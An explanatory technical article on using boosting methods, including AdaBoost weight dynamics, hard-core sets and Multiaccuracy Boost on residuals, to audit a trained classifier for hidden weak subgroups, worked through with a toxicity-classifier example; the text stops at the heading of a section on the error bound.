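# Using Boosting to Find the Groups of Inputs a Classifier Gets Wrong

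## What boosting does and why average accuracy hides weak groups

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many crude predictors into one accurate one. Each round of training adds a simple rule, fitted with more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Researchers developed boosting to improve predictions, but it can also help find the kinds of input on which an already trained classifier fails, including kinds that nobody thought to label in advance.

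A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The classifiers discussed here have two categories. They compute the probability of one category and compare it with a threshold, usually 0.5. Developers test a classifier on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that they kept out of its training. They usually summarize the results as accuracy, the share of held-out examples on which the classifier's answer matches the label. Because accuracy is an average over the whole test, it can be high even when the classifier does very badly on one kind of input.

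### Ninety per cent overall, forty per cent in one group

Suppose, as a running example, that a website uses a classifier to flag toxic comments. The developers test it on 1,000 held-out validation comments and count 100 errors, so its accuracy is 90%. Of these comments, 100 are non-toxic but quote an insult to report it, such as "He called me a pathetic idiot, can a moderator step in?" The classifier wrongly flags 60 of those 100 and makes the other 40 errors on the remaining 900 comments.

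The error rate is therefore 60% in the quoted-insult group and 4.4% everywhere else. The overall rate of 10% is the average of the two weighted by share of the data, a tenth of 60% plus nine tenths of 4.4%. Because the group is small, its errors have little effect on the average. If the classifier had got all 100 of the group's comments wrong, overall accuracy would still have been 86%. A group of ten comments with the same 60% error rate would lower overall accuracy by about half a percentage point, which few developers would notice.

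If the comments that quote an insult were marked, a simple calculation would reveal the problem, but usually they aren't. Here, a group is any set of inputs that share a property, whether or not the data record it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) named the unrecorded case hidden stratification and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of medical images.

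Recorded categories can miss large differences in accuracy. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images, where its accuracy was 0.87. When they split the images by recorded attributes such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they used a clustering algorithm to form 15 groups from the images' features and the model's own predictions, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. In the worst group, the model caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the images without one. This is partly due to the method, since a cluster formed partly on high scores is bound to contain many false alarms. The share of patients with the condition also ranged from 8% to 61% across clusters, which by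 itself affects accuracy. But the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one and does not depend on this share, also varied more across the clusters (0.67 to 0.89) than across the recorded attributes (0.82 to 0.88).

The quoted-insult group has real counterparts too. *HateCheck* (2020) is a suite of tests for hate-speech detectors by Röttger and colleagues. Two of its tests cover counter-speech, meaning comments that answer or denounce hate. On these, the toxicity classifier Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, got 15.6% and 18.4% of cases right, while its accuracy over the whole suite was 77%, according to *Learning from the Worst* (2020). In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues found the same failure at a much lower rate. Perspective's toxicity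 score wrongly flagged 20% of expert-written replies that repeat hateful language in order to rebut it, and GPT-4 flagged 8.9%. The gap between Perspective's results on the two sets of comments suggests that the error rate depends heavily on how the test comments were written, so an invented rate of 60% is plausible but not typical.

Newer systems still have this problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services over-moderate counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. Perspective is being phased out and platforms are turning to large language models, but *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight newer systems on reclaimed slurs and found that none reliably matched the judgement of the communities concerned.

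### How AdaBoost works

Kearns and Valiant asked whether a learning method that does only slightly better than random guessing can be used to build one of arbitrarily high accuracy. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it can, and boosting began with that proof. His construction trains one rule, then a second on data filtered so that the first is right only about half the time, then a third on examples where the first two disagree, and takes a majority vote of the three. If each rule errs on at most 10% of its own data, the vote errs on at most 2.8%, and repeating the construction lowers the error further. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, turned the idea into a practical algorithm, AdaBoost, which doesn't need to know in advance how accurate the rules will be. Friedman (2001),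 in *Greedy Function Approximation*, recast boosting as gradient descent on an error measure, which gave gradient boosting.

AdaBoost relies on a weak learner, a simple learning method whose rules need only do slightly better than chance on weighted data. A common choice produces rules that test a single condition, such as whether a comment contains a certain word. An example weight is the importance that boosting gives one example in the current round, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted error of a rule is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong, which equals the ordinary error rate when all the weights are equal.

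Call the number of training examples m. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Give every example the weight 1/m.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted examples to obtain a rule.
3. Compute the rule's weighted error, e.
4. Give the rule a vote of a = 0.5 ln((1 − e)/e), where ln is the natural logarithm.
5. Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by exp(a), and the weight of each example it got right by exp(−a).
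6. Divide every weight by the new total, Z, so that the weights add up to 1 again.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

To classify a new comment, the model adds the weight *a* for each rule that answers "toxic" and subtracts it for each rule that answers "non-toxic". It labels the comment toxic if the total is positive and non-toxic if the total is negative.

The formula for the vote gives more accurate rules more influence. A rule with a weighted error of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, gets a vote of zero. If the error is above 0.5, the vote is negative, and Wu points out in *Ensemble Methods* that the model then uses the rule with its answers reversed.

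The formula for a in step 4 also minimises the total weight after step 5. That total is Z = (1 − e) exp(−a) + e exp(a), because a share 1 − e of the weight has shrunk and a share e has grown. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives exp(2a) = (1 − e)/e, which is step 4, and the smallest total is then Z = 2√(e(1 − e)). A small Z is desirable because the product of the Z values over all rounds is an upper limit on the training error, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong. Schapire (2002) explains why in *Advances in Boosting*. When the final vote gets an example wrong, the true label y (+1 or −1) and the total of the votes f have opposite signs, or f is zero, so exp(−yf) is at least 1. The average of exp(−yf) over the training set is therefore at least the training error, and retracing the weight updates shows that this average equals the product of the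 Z values.

Writing g = 0.5 − e for a rule's advantage over guessing turns the limit into a form that is easier to read:

training error ≤ product of √(1 − 4g²) over the rounds ≤ exp(−2 × sum of g² over the rounds).

Suppose every rule is wrong on 40% of the weight, so g = 0.1 in every round. After 346 rounds the right-hand side falls below 0.001. With 1,000 training examples, an error rate below 0.001 means no errors, so the combined rules fit the training set perfectly even though each one is right on only 60% of the weight.

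The guarantee assumes that the weak learner keeps finding rules better than chance on whatever weights it receives, which may not happen. Freund and Schapire expected finding such rules to get harder as the weights move away from the original data. The guarantee also covers only the training examples. A model can fit those perfectly and still do badly on new inputs, so Freund and Schapire discuss setting some examples aside and choosing the number of rounds that gives the lowest error on them.

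### The toxicity classifier as round one

Steps 3 to 6 work the same way wherever the rule came from, so the finished toxicity classifier can replace the first rule, with the 1,000 validation comments as the examples.

Each comment starts with a weight of 0.001. The classifier gets 100 wrong, so e = 0.10 and its vote is a = 0.5 ln(0.9/0.1) = 0.5 ln 9, or about 1.10. Since exp(a) = 3, step 5 triples the weight of each misclassified comment to 0.003 and divides the weight of each correctly classified comment by three. The new total is Z = 2√(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. After dividing by Z, each misclassified comment has a weight of 0.005, which is nine times the weight of each correctly classified comment (1/1800, or about 0.00056).

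| Comments | Number | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted insult, classifier wrong | 60 | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Quoted insult, classifier right | 40 | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| All others, classifier wrong | 40 | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| All others, classifier right | 860 | 86.0% | 47.8% |

The quoted-insult group has gone from 10% of the total weight to 32.2%. This happened without the algorithm having any information about the group, because boosting gives more weight to misclassified inputs and the errors are concentrated there.

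The 100 errors now hold exactly half the weight. Freund and Schapire note that for any rule with yes-or-no answers, the update brings that rule's own weighted error to exactly 0.5, so a second rule that copied the classifier would get a vote of zero. A group's new share of the weight is therefore half its share of the errors plus half its share of the correct answers. In the example, half of 60/100 plus half of 40/900 gives 32.2%. A group with 10% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers would have stayed at 10%. The rise in a group's share measures how far the errors concentrate in that group, whatever the classifier's overall accuracy.

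The shift also changes which rules the weak learner will favour. A rule that is right on every quoted-insult comment and on only half the weight everywhere else would have an error of 0.45 under the original equal weights, barely better than guessing. Under the new weights its error would be 0.34, and a search for the rule with the lowest weighted error would be much more likely to pick it. Its vote would be about 0.33, too small to overturn the classifier's 1.10 on any comment, so correcting the false alarms would take further rounds. But if the learner picks that rule in round two, the choice already suggests that quoted insults are a weak group.

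The weight update depends only on whether the classifier's answer matches the label, so a comment that the classifier got right but an annotator mislabelled gains weight just as a real failure does. Also, fitting new rules to the 1,000 validation comments turns those comments into training data, so they can no longer serve as an independent test of anything the rules appear to reveal.

### Gradient boosting and residuals

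AdaBoost's update treats all errors alike, so a non-toxic comment that the classifier scored at 0.51 gains as much weight as one it scored at 0.99. Gradient boosting keeps the size and direction of each error by working with residuals. A residual is the classifier's predicted probability minus the true label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic). It is positive when the score is too high, as with a non-toxic comment scored at 0.9 (residual +0.9), and negative when the score is too low, as with a toxic comment scored at 0.2 (residual −0.8).

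In its simplest form, which uses squared error, boosting starts by predicting the average label for every example. It computes each example's residual (the prediction minus the label), fits a simple rule to predict the residuals from the inputs, and subtracts the rule's output from the predictions. It then repeats these steps with the new residuals. Friedman defines the residual as the label minus the prediction, so he adds the rule's output instead of subtracting it, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

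The rules are often small regression trees, which divide the inputs by a few yes-or-no questions and predict one number for each resulting region. Under squared error, that number is the average residual in the region. Suppose, in our example, that the classifier gave the 60 wrongly flagged comments a score of 0.9 and the other 40 comments in the group a score of 0.1. The average residual in the group is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1)/100 = 0.58. If the residuals on the remaining comments roughly cancel out, a tree that splits on whether a comment quotes an insult will predict 0.58 for comments that do and about zero for the rest. Subtracting 0.58 lowers the scores of the wrongly flagged comments from 0.9 to 0.32, which is below the threshold.

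It also lowers the prediction for the other 40 comments from 0.1 to −0.48, which can't be a probability. For classification, Friedman therefore makes the corrections on a logarithmic scale and converts the result back into probabilities. Each new rule still has to predict the gap between label and probability. His general scheme also covers other error measures. Each round calculates, for every example, which way to change the prediction to reduce the error and how steeply the error would fall, then fits the next rule to those values. For squared error, they are the ordinary residuals.

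Schapire shows that AdaBoost's weights are proportional to the slope of its error measure, exp(−yf). He also shows that replacing this measure with the one used in logistic regression makes each weight proportional to 1/(1 + exp(yf)), which is the probability the model gives to the wrong label, or the size of the residual. A non-toxic comment scored at 0.9 then weighs nine times as much as one scored at 0.1.

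Audits mostly use the residual form because a rule fitted to residuals directly describes the classifier's mistakes, for example "scores are 0.58 too high on comments that quote an insult". An AdaBoost rule predicts toxicity, and a reader has to work out from the weights why the algorithm chose it. The residual form can also start from an existing classifier without any change to the method, by using the classifier's predictions instead of the constant in the first step.

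### Improving a model and auditing one

Boosting was designed to produce a better predictor. A developer who wants one needs only the final vote and can ignore the weights and individual rules once training ends. An audit examines a finished model to find where it fails. Its findings come from those weights, which grow large on certain comments, or from a rule that predicts large residuals, and it may not use the combined model at all.

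A developer and an auditor would also judge a boosting run differently. If three hundred small rules raise accuracy from 90% to 97%, the developer has a good result, but the auditor may have nothing that a person could recognise as a group. The auditor could succeed with a single rule that hardly changes accuracy, if it picks out comments that quote an insult. The guarantee on training error is also not enough for the auditor. It limits how many training examples the final vote gets wrong, but it doesn't ensure that a heavily weighted set of comments shares any property or that the same set would turn up again in fresh data.

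## Reading the example weights of a boosting run

The simplest boosting audit uses only the recorded example weights. If an example's weight stays high or keeps returning to a high value, the rules keep getting that example wrong. If many such examples share a property, the property may mark a weak group. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run AdaBoost on labelled examples for several thousand rounds and save every example's weight in every round.
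2. Summarise each example's weights in one number, either their mean or their entropy (explained below).
3. Use this number to separate examples whose weights died away from examples whose weights stayed active.
4. Look for regions of the data, or shared properties, where the active examples gather.

With 1,000 comments and 5,000 rounds, the record holds five million numbers, which any laptop can store.

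### Easy and hard examples

Caprile, Furlanello and Merler (2002), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost Weights Tells You What's Hard to Classify*, tested this procedure on synthetic data. In one experiment, they ran AdaBoost for 5,000 rounds on 400 points in the plane, drawn from four overlapping clouds of 100 points each, with two clouds in each class. Some weights fell quickly to zero, apart from occasional bursts, while the others kept rising and falling with no visible pattern. For one point whose weight fell to zero, more than 80% of the recorded weights were below one in a million. No weight settled at a positive value. Caprile and colleagues call the points with vanishing weights easy and the rest hard.

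They explain the difference using a variant of AdaBoost in which each rule trains on a random sample that is more likely to include heavier points. Rules classify an easy point correctly even when the sample leaves it out, so its weight keeps shrinking. Rules often misclassify a hard point when the sample leaves it out, so its weight grows until a sample includes it. The rule trained on that sample then classifies the point correctly, and its weight falls again.

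The mean is the obvious summary of such a history, but Caprile and colleagues also tried entropy, which measures how widely a point's weight varies. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 equal bins and counted the share f of rounds in which the weight fell into each bin. The entropy is minus the sum of f × log₂ f over the bins. A weight that stays in one bin has an entropy of 0, and one that falls equally often into each of eight bins has an entropy of 3.

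The bin width has to shrink as the number of examples grows, because the average weight shrinks too. The average weight among 400 points is 0.0025, or two and a half bins of width 0.001. Among 1,000 comments it is 0.001, or one bin, so a comment whose weight swung between 0.0001 and 0.0009 would have an entropy of zero and look easy. An auditor with 1,000 comments would need 2,500 bins to keep the average weight at two and a half bins.

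The paper checks the two summaries against a separate way of telling easy points from hard ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which judges whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution, to compare each point's weights in the first 3,000 rounds with its weights in all 5,000. The test always rejected a common distribution for points with a mean weight near zero. It usually did not for points with higher means, which suggests that a hard point's weights have a stable distribution even though they keep changing. A cut-off on the mean reproduced this division with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.96. A cut-off on entropy gave 0.99 and 0.90, and the paper concludes that entropy identifies the easy points with more confidence.

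These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The paper defines precision from false negatives and recall from false positives, the reverse of common usage, so the numbers aren't comparable with precision and recall elsewhere. The benchmark also uses the same weights as the two summaries, and the 3,000 rounds are part of the 5,000, so the comparison shows how well different summaries of one run agree. It doesn't test whether the points are hard by any outside standard.

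A second experiment gives better evidence that the division matters. Caprile and colleagues scattered 400 points over a rectangle and separated the classes by a line that was wavy on the left and straight on the right. They used entropy to label 111 of the points as hard. A new model trained on those 111 points alone gave different predictions from the original model on only 0.55% of 10,000 test points, so the 289 easy points had almost no effect on the original model's boundary.

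The hard points lay mostly near that boundary, and more densely along the wavy part. Averaging the entropy of neighbouring points, with nearer points given more influence, produced a map of such regions. The map was then used to choose new training data, starting from 40 points and adding 10 at a time where entropy was high. This lowered the error faster than adding points at random. At first it also did better than adding points where the model's vote was closest, but on the wavy data the closest-vote method overtook it after about 400 points.

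An audit needs groups of inputs that share more than being near the boundary. The 111 points ran along the whole line and had little in common except that the other class was close by. In a set of comments, a similar list would probably mix quoted insults with mild insults, sarcasm and comments with disputed labels. The auditor has to compare how often different kinds of comments are hard to find a group in that list. If 28% of all comments are hard (the share in the wavy experiment) but 70% of comments containing a quotation are, comments with quotations deserve a closer look.

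### Why to average over many rounds

The weights from the last round alone can rank the examples falsely, so it helps to keep a record of the weights from every round. *The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, 2004) works through a case with three examples and three rules, each wrong on exactly one example. The examples are equally hard by symmetry, and they start with equal weights. AdaBoost always picks the rule with the lowest weighted error, and the weights soon approach a repeating cycle, so any single round ranks some examples as harder than others.

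| Round in the cycle | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chosen rule is wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | B |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 | C |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |

Only the average gives the correct answer. After the first of these rounds, C looks more than twice as hard as A, but after the next, A looks hardest.

Rudin and colleagues derive a shorter form of the AdaBoost update that shows why the weights keep changing. If the chosen rule has a weighted error of e, the update divides the weight of each example the rule got right by 2(1 − e) and the weight of each example it got wrong by 2e. Both divisors equal 1 only when e is 0.5, so the weights can't settle as long as the weak learner keeps finding rules that beat chance by some fixed amount. The weights do settle if no weighted vote of the available rules can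 classify every training example correctly, and the weights from a late round are then as informative as an average over rounds.

Rudin and colleagues also proved that when the weights cycle, they do so only on the examples with the smallest margin. The margin is the share of the vote for the right answer minus the share for the wrong one. The weights of all other examples go to zero, which is consistent with the split between easy and hard points in the earlier experiments.

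They also show that if each rule gets a certain set of examples either all right or all wrong, weight can move among those examples without disturbing the cycle. For instance, weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30 can become 0.22, 0.09 and 0.29. Only the total of 0.60 affects the algorithm, so the total weight of a set of similar comments is more informative than their ranking by weight within the set.

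Cycles are common in small problems, but long runs can be less regular. In one case, Rudin and colleagues saw the algorithm move in and out of a 14-round cycle and apparently settle into it only after more than 13,000 rounds. Slightly different starting weights led to quite different runs. Rudin and colleagues later asked whether AdaBoost always reaches a cycle eventually, and Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, showed that it doesn't. Wang worked with language models to construct a counterexample with 2,500 examples and eight rules, and checked the finite calculations in exact arithmetic.

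An example's average weight over the rounds can converge even when the weights never repeat. Belanich and Ortiz proved this in *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (2012) under several conditions, one of which, as Wang notes, is that ties between the best rules eventually stop. They did not show how many rounds a given data set needs. A practical check is to compute the averages for each half of a long run, and again for a run with slightly altered starting weights, and to trust only the examples that rank high each time.

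### Boosting as a game

The three-example case also shows what a hard set of examples is in theory. In a two-player game, the weigher spreads a total weight of 1 over the examples, and the chooser picks a rule. The weigher tries to maximize the rule's weighted error, and the chooser tries to minimize it.

With equal weights on A, B and C, every rule has an error of 1/3. Any other weighting puts less than 1/3 on some example, and the rule that fails only on that example has a lower error. The weigher therefore can't force an error above 1/3. The chooser can guarantee the same figure by giving the three rules equal votes, because then only a third of the votes on each example are wrong.

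The two figures match in every game of this type, by a theorem of von Neumann that Rudin and colleagues apply to boosting. Call a rule useful if its weighted error is at most 0.5 − g, where g is the required advantage over guessing. If every weighting has a useful rule, then there is a fixed vote of the rules in which at most a 0.5 − g share of the votes on each example is wrong, so the majority is right on every example. If no such vote exists, then some weighting has no useful rule.

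AdaBoost plays this game round by round, but it doesn't always find the best strategy. Rudin and colleagues built a case with eight examples in which a third of AdaBoost's vote was wrong on some examples, although another vote would have been at most 5/16 wrong on every example. The average weights from a run can therefore differ from the hardest weighting of the examples.

In the game, it is best to put weight on examples that many rules get wrong. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, whose errors overlap so little that at least four of the five are right on every example. Picking a classifier at random for each answer gives an error rate of 20% on the worst tenth of the examples, compared with 100% if all five failed on the same tenth.

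### Stalled runs and hard-core sets

A boosting run stalls when the weak learner can't find a rule that beats chance by the required margin. The current weights then show where the available rules fail, assuming the weak learner searched all of them. But the failure may involve very few inputs. Suppose a validation set of 1,000 comments contains the same comment twice, once labelled toxic and once non-toxic. With half the weight on each copy, every rule has a weighted error of exactly 0.5, so the run stalls because of a labelling mistake in two comments.

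To rule this out, the auditor has to limit the weight of any single example. The weights sum to 1, so if none exceeds 0.02, they must cover at least 50 examples. Klivans and Servedio, in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, also measure spread by the largest weight on any single input. After round one of the toxicity example, the largest weight was 0.005, so the weighting covered at least 200 comments.

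With such a limit in place, a stall is evidence about a sizeable set of inputs, and a theorem from complexity theory describes when a stall must occur. Impagliazzo proved this theorem, the hard-core lemma, in 1995 for functions with yes-or-no answers and for circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) explains it as follows. If every circuit of a certain size gets a function wrong on at least 1% of inputs, different circuits might still fail on different inputs. The lemma shows that there is nevertheless one fixed set, containing a substantial share of all inputs, on which every circuit below some smaller size does barely better than guessing.

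*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) recounts that Nisan found a proof using von Neumann's theorem. Impagliazzo's own proof builds the set step by step, and Klivans and Servedio showed that his procedure is a boosting algorithm. For the 1,000 comments and a target error rate of 5%, the procedure would run like this.

1. Give every comment a weight of 1. The weights don't have to add up to 1 here.
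2. Find a rule whose share of the total weight on wrong answers is at most 0.5 − g. If there is none, stop.
3. For each comment, count how many of the rules so far are right and subtract the number that are wrong. Call the result the lead.
4. Set the weight to 1 if the lead is zero or negative, reduce it gradually as the lead grows, and set it to 0 once the lead is large.
5. If the total weight is below 50, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

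If the procedure stops at step 5, the total weight is below 50. Each comment with a lead of zero or less has a weight of 1, so there are fewer than 50 of them, and a majority vote of the rules is right on more than 95% of the comments. If the procedure stops at step 2, the total weight is still at least 50, no comment has a weight above 1, and no available rule beats chance by g. The procedure must stop in one of these two ways within on the order of 1/(0.05² × g²) rounds, which is 40,000 for g = 0.1. Klivans and Servedio found that other boosting algorithms need fewer rounds.

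When the procedure stalls, it leaves a weight on each input. One can turn these weights into a set by including each input with probability equal to its weight. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) proves that some set obtained this way is at least as large as required and still hard, since the advantage over guessing grows by at most a factor of four.

The largest possible share for such a set is twice the error rate. Feldman notes in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) that Holenstein was the first to reach it. The share can't be larger because, if an available rule gets only 100 of 1,000 comments wrong, it is right more than half the time on any set of more than 200 of them.

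Suppose that, besides the 100 non-toxic comments that quote an insult, the validation set contains 100 toxic comments that use the same insults directly. If the rules test only for single words, and the words are distributed alike in both groups, every rule labels equally many comments "toxic" in each group, so its error on the 200 comments is 50%. These comments are therefore a hard-core set, and one that an auditor would want to find. A person who reads them would see that the non-toxic comments quote the insults and the toxic ones don't, a difference that no single-word rule can detect.

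The lemma doesn't guarantee such a region for every difficult task, because the hard set is hard only for rules much simpler than those that failed overall. Blanc and colleagues proved that this gap in complexity is unavoidable. One of their examples is the function that is yes when most of k yes-or-no attributes are yes. For large k, a rule that uses half of the attributes agrees with this function on less than 80% of inputs. Yet on any set that contains a fixed share of the inputs, some single attribute beats chance by an amount on the order of 1/√k. The task is hard because it depends on many weak clues, and there is no region where all of them fail.

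### Keeping the weights spread out

Ordinary AdaBoost puts no limit on an example's weight. The weight is proportional to exp(−yf), so an example with yf = −5, which the vote gets badly wrong, has about 148 times the weight of one on the boundary. In the logistic version of boosting, the ratio is slightly less than 2, because the weight before division by the total is 1/2 on the boundary and can't exceed 1. One example can still hold a large share of the total if the other examples' weights shrink, so the auditor still needs to check the largest share.

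Smooth boosting algorithms keep the weights spread out. Zhai and colleagues let an optimiser choose the weights but cap each one at 1/(αn), where n is the number of examples and α is the smallest share of the data that the weighting must cover. For a weak group of 100 comments among 1,000, α = 0.1 would cap each weight at 0.01. A larger α would force some weight outside the group, and a much smaller one would allow the weight to collect on a few odd comments.

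A limit also reduces the influence of mislabelled examples, a known weakness of AdaBoost, which concentrates weight on them. But Blanc and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, smooth boosting needs about 1/g² times as many examples as the weak learner does, up to logarithmic factors. Without the limit, a factor of 1/g is enough in principle, though the efficient algorithms now known also need 1/g². At g = 0.1, ignoring constants, the 1/g² factor is about 100 and the 1/g factor is about 10. An auditor with 1,000 comments can therefore expect to find only patterns that the rules can easily detect.

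### Hard for the rules or hard for the deployed model

Example weights are limited mainly because they show what is hard for the rules in the boosting run, which may differ from what a deployed model gets wrong. Caprile and colleagues note that their entropy map depends on the type of rule they boost. Rules that test for single words will tend to misclassify sarcastic insults made of polite words, so those comments will keep high weights even if the deployed classifier recognises them. The opposite error matters more in an audit. If a newly coined insult never appeared in the classifier's training data, the classifier may miss it every time, while a rule trained on the validation comments can learn to detect it in one round. The weights of those comments then fall towards zero, which makes them look easy even though the deployed classifier has a serious problem with them.

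Boosting copies of the deployed model's own architecture would narrow the difference, but would require training a new model in every round. The copies would also learn from different data than the deployed model did, so they could still fail on different inputs.

A remedy that takes less computation is to use the deployed classifier as round one, as in the toxicity example. After that round, though, the weights only show which examples the classifier got wrong. Zhai and colleagues show that, for a single fixed classifier, the error rate on the worst share α of the data is the overall error rate divided by α, capped at 100%. With 100 errors in 1,000 comments, the worst tenth has an error rate of 100% and the worst fifth has an error rate of 50%, whether the errors form a group or fall at random.

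Evidence of a group has to come from the next few rules, such as one that does well on quoted insults. If the weak learner stalls immediately, none of the available rules can separate the classifier's errors from its correct answers. The errors may be scattered, the labels may be wrong, or the errors may share a property that none of the rules test for.

In later rounds, the weights reflect the classifier's errors less and less. If the classifier got all 100 direct insults right, they hold 5.6% of the weight after round one. A weak learner limited to single-word rules might next choose one that answers "non-toxic" whenever an insult appears and is right on half the weight on the other examples. This rule has a weighted error of 0.37, so the update lowers the quoted insults' share of the weight from 32.2% to 25.4% and raises the direct insults' share to 7.6%. The two shares will tend to move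 closer until single-word rules do no better than chance on the two sets together. The direct insults would then look as hard as the quoted ones, even though the classifier got them all right.

Starting from the classifier's errors therefore closes the gap only under three conditions. The examples must come from outside the classifier's training data, because a model that fits its training data closely makes few errors there. The rules must be able to detect the property that the errors share. The auditor must also read the first few rounds separately instead of averaging them with thousands of later ones. This is because the classifier votes only once, which multiplies the weight of its errors by nine relative to its correct answers, while the votes of the other rules keep accumulating.

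## Auditing a finished classifier by boosting on its residuals

When ordinary boosting starts from a finished classifier, the later rounds reveal less and less about that classifier. Training each new rule to predict the classifier's residuals avoids much of this problem. Multiaccuracy Boost, a procedure from *Multiaccuracy* by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), works this way.

The procedure needs only black-box access, so the person running it has to be able to submit inputs and read the scores but doesn't have to see the classifier's code, training data or internal layers. It also needs an audit set of labelled examples that weren't used in the classifier's training. The auditor is a simple model, such as a small regression tree, that learns from the audit set to predict the residuals.

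### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is the property that a classifier's scores are nearly unbiased on every group that a given class of auditors can pick out. Let f(x) be the score of input x and y(x) its label, 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. Let C be a class of functions that assign each input a number between −1 and 1. The classifier is multiaccurate for C, with tolerance α, if every function c in C satisfies

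|E[c(x) × (f(x) − y(x))]| ≤ α,

where E is the average over the inputs the classifier is meant to handle. The 2018 paper leaves out the absolute value and includes the negative of each group function in C instead. The published version, *Multiaccuracy* by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), puts it in.

If c is 1 on a group and 0 everywhere else, the left-hand side is the group's share of the data times the size of its average residual. We call this product the violation. The comments that quote an insult make up a tenth of the data and have an average residual of 0.58, so their violation is 0.058.

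Because the violation depends on the group's share, a small group can pass the audit even with a large bias. At α = 0.02, a group of 30 comments among 1,000 with the same average residual of 0.58 has a violation of about 0.017, so the audit would not report it.

The class C has to be limited. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of exactly those inputs it got wrong. Those inputs have nothing in common except the errors. Kim and colleagues add that passing every possible test would require learning the true label of every input, which is impossible from a small sample. They therefore choose a C that a simple learning method can handle, such as all combinations of up to four attributes.

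The property comes from Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They called it multi-accuracy in expectation and treated it as weaker than multicalibration, which also requires predictions to be nearly unbiased within each group at each predicted level. In their example, everyone in a group has a true probability of one half, but a predictor gives half the members a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The predictor satisfies multi-accuracy because its scores are right on average, but it isn't multicalibrated because only half of the people scored at 1 have the outcome. This difference matters most when an institution acts on the scores. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a system for selecting high-risk patients whose calibration errors differed by race, which can lead to unequal access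 to care when a threshold decides who gets help.

### The steps of Multiaccuracy Boost

The person running the audit chooses a learning method for the auditor, a tolerance α and a step size η. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Split the inputs into those the original classifier scores above 0.5 and those it scores at 0.5 or below. This split stays fixed.
2. Compute the residual f − y of every audit example, using the current scores.
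3. Train the auditor three times, once on all the inputs and once on each half of the split, treating residuals outside the chosen part as zero. Each training produces a function h with values between −1 and 1.
4. For each h, compute the average of h × (f − y) over the audit set, and keep the h with the largest result.
5. If that result is at most α, stop.
6. Otherwise multiply the odds of every input in the chosen part by exp(−ηh) and return to step 2, if possible with fresh audit examples.

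The odds of a score f are f/(1 − f), so a score of 0.9 has odds of 9. Step 6 lowers scores where h is positive, because the auditor has detected that they are too high, and raises scores where h is negative. Working on the odds keeps every score between 0 and 1.

The split in step 1 exposes errors that would otherwise cancel. Suppose a group contains 50 non-toxic comments scored at 0.9 and 50 toxic comments scored at 0.1. The classifier gets all 100 wrong, but their average residual is zero, so a rule that picks out the group shows no bias. If the audit covers only comments scored above 0.5, the same rule picks out just the 50 non-toxic ones and has a violation of 0.045.

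### A worked audit

In the running example, suppose the auditor trains on all 1,000 comments and returns h = 1 for comments that quote an insult and h = 0 for the rest. As before, the 60 wrongly flagged comments have a score of 0.9 and the other 40 in the group have a score of 0.1. With a step size of 1, each update divides the odds for each comment in the group by e, about 2.72. If the auditor returns the same rule every time, the scores change as follows.

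| Updates so far | Score of the 60 errors | Score of the other 40 | Violation | Errors left in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.058 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, the audit stops after one update because 0.048 is within the tolerance. The classifier still flags all 60 comments. With α = 0.02, the audit stops after three updates, and all 60 comments score below the threshold of 0.5.

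The first run, at α = 0.05, repaired almost nothing, but both runs gave the same information about where the classifier fails. In round one, the auditor returned a rule that picks out quoted insults, with a violation of 0.058. An audit should therefore save every h and its violation, because the corrected scores alone would make the first run look like a failure.

### The error bound

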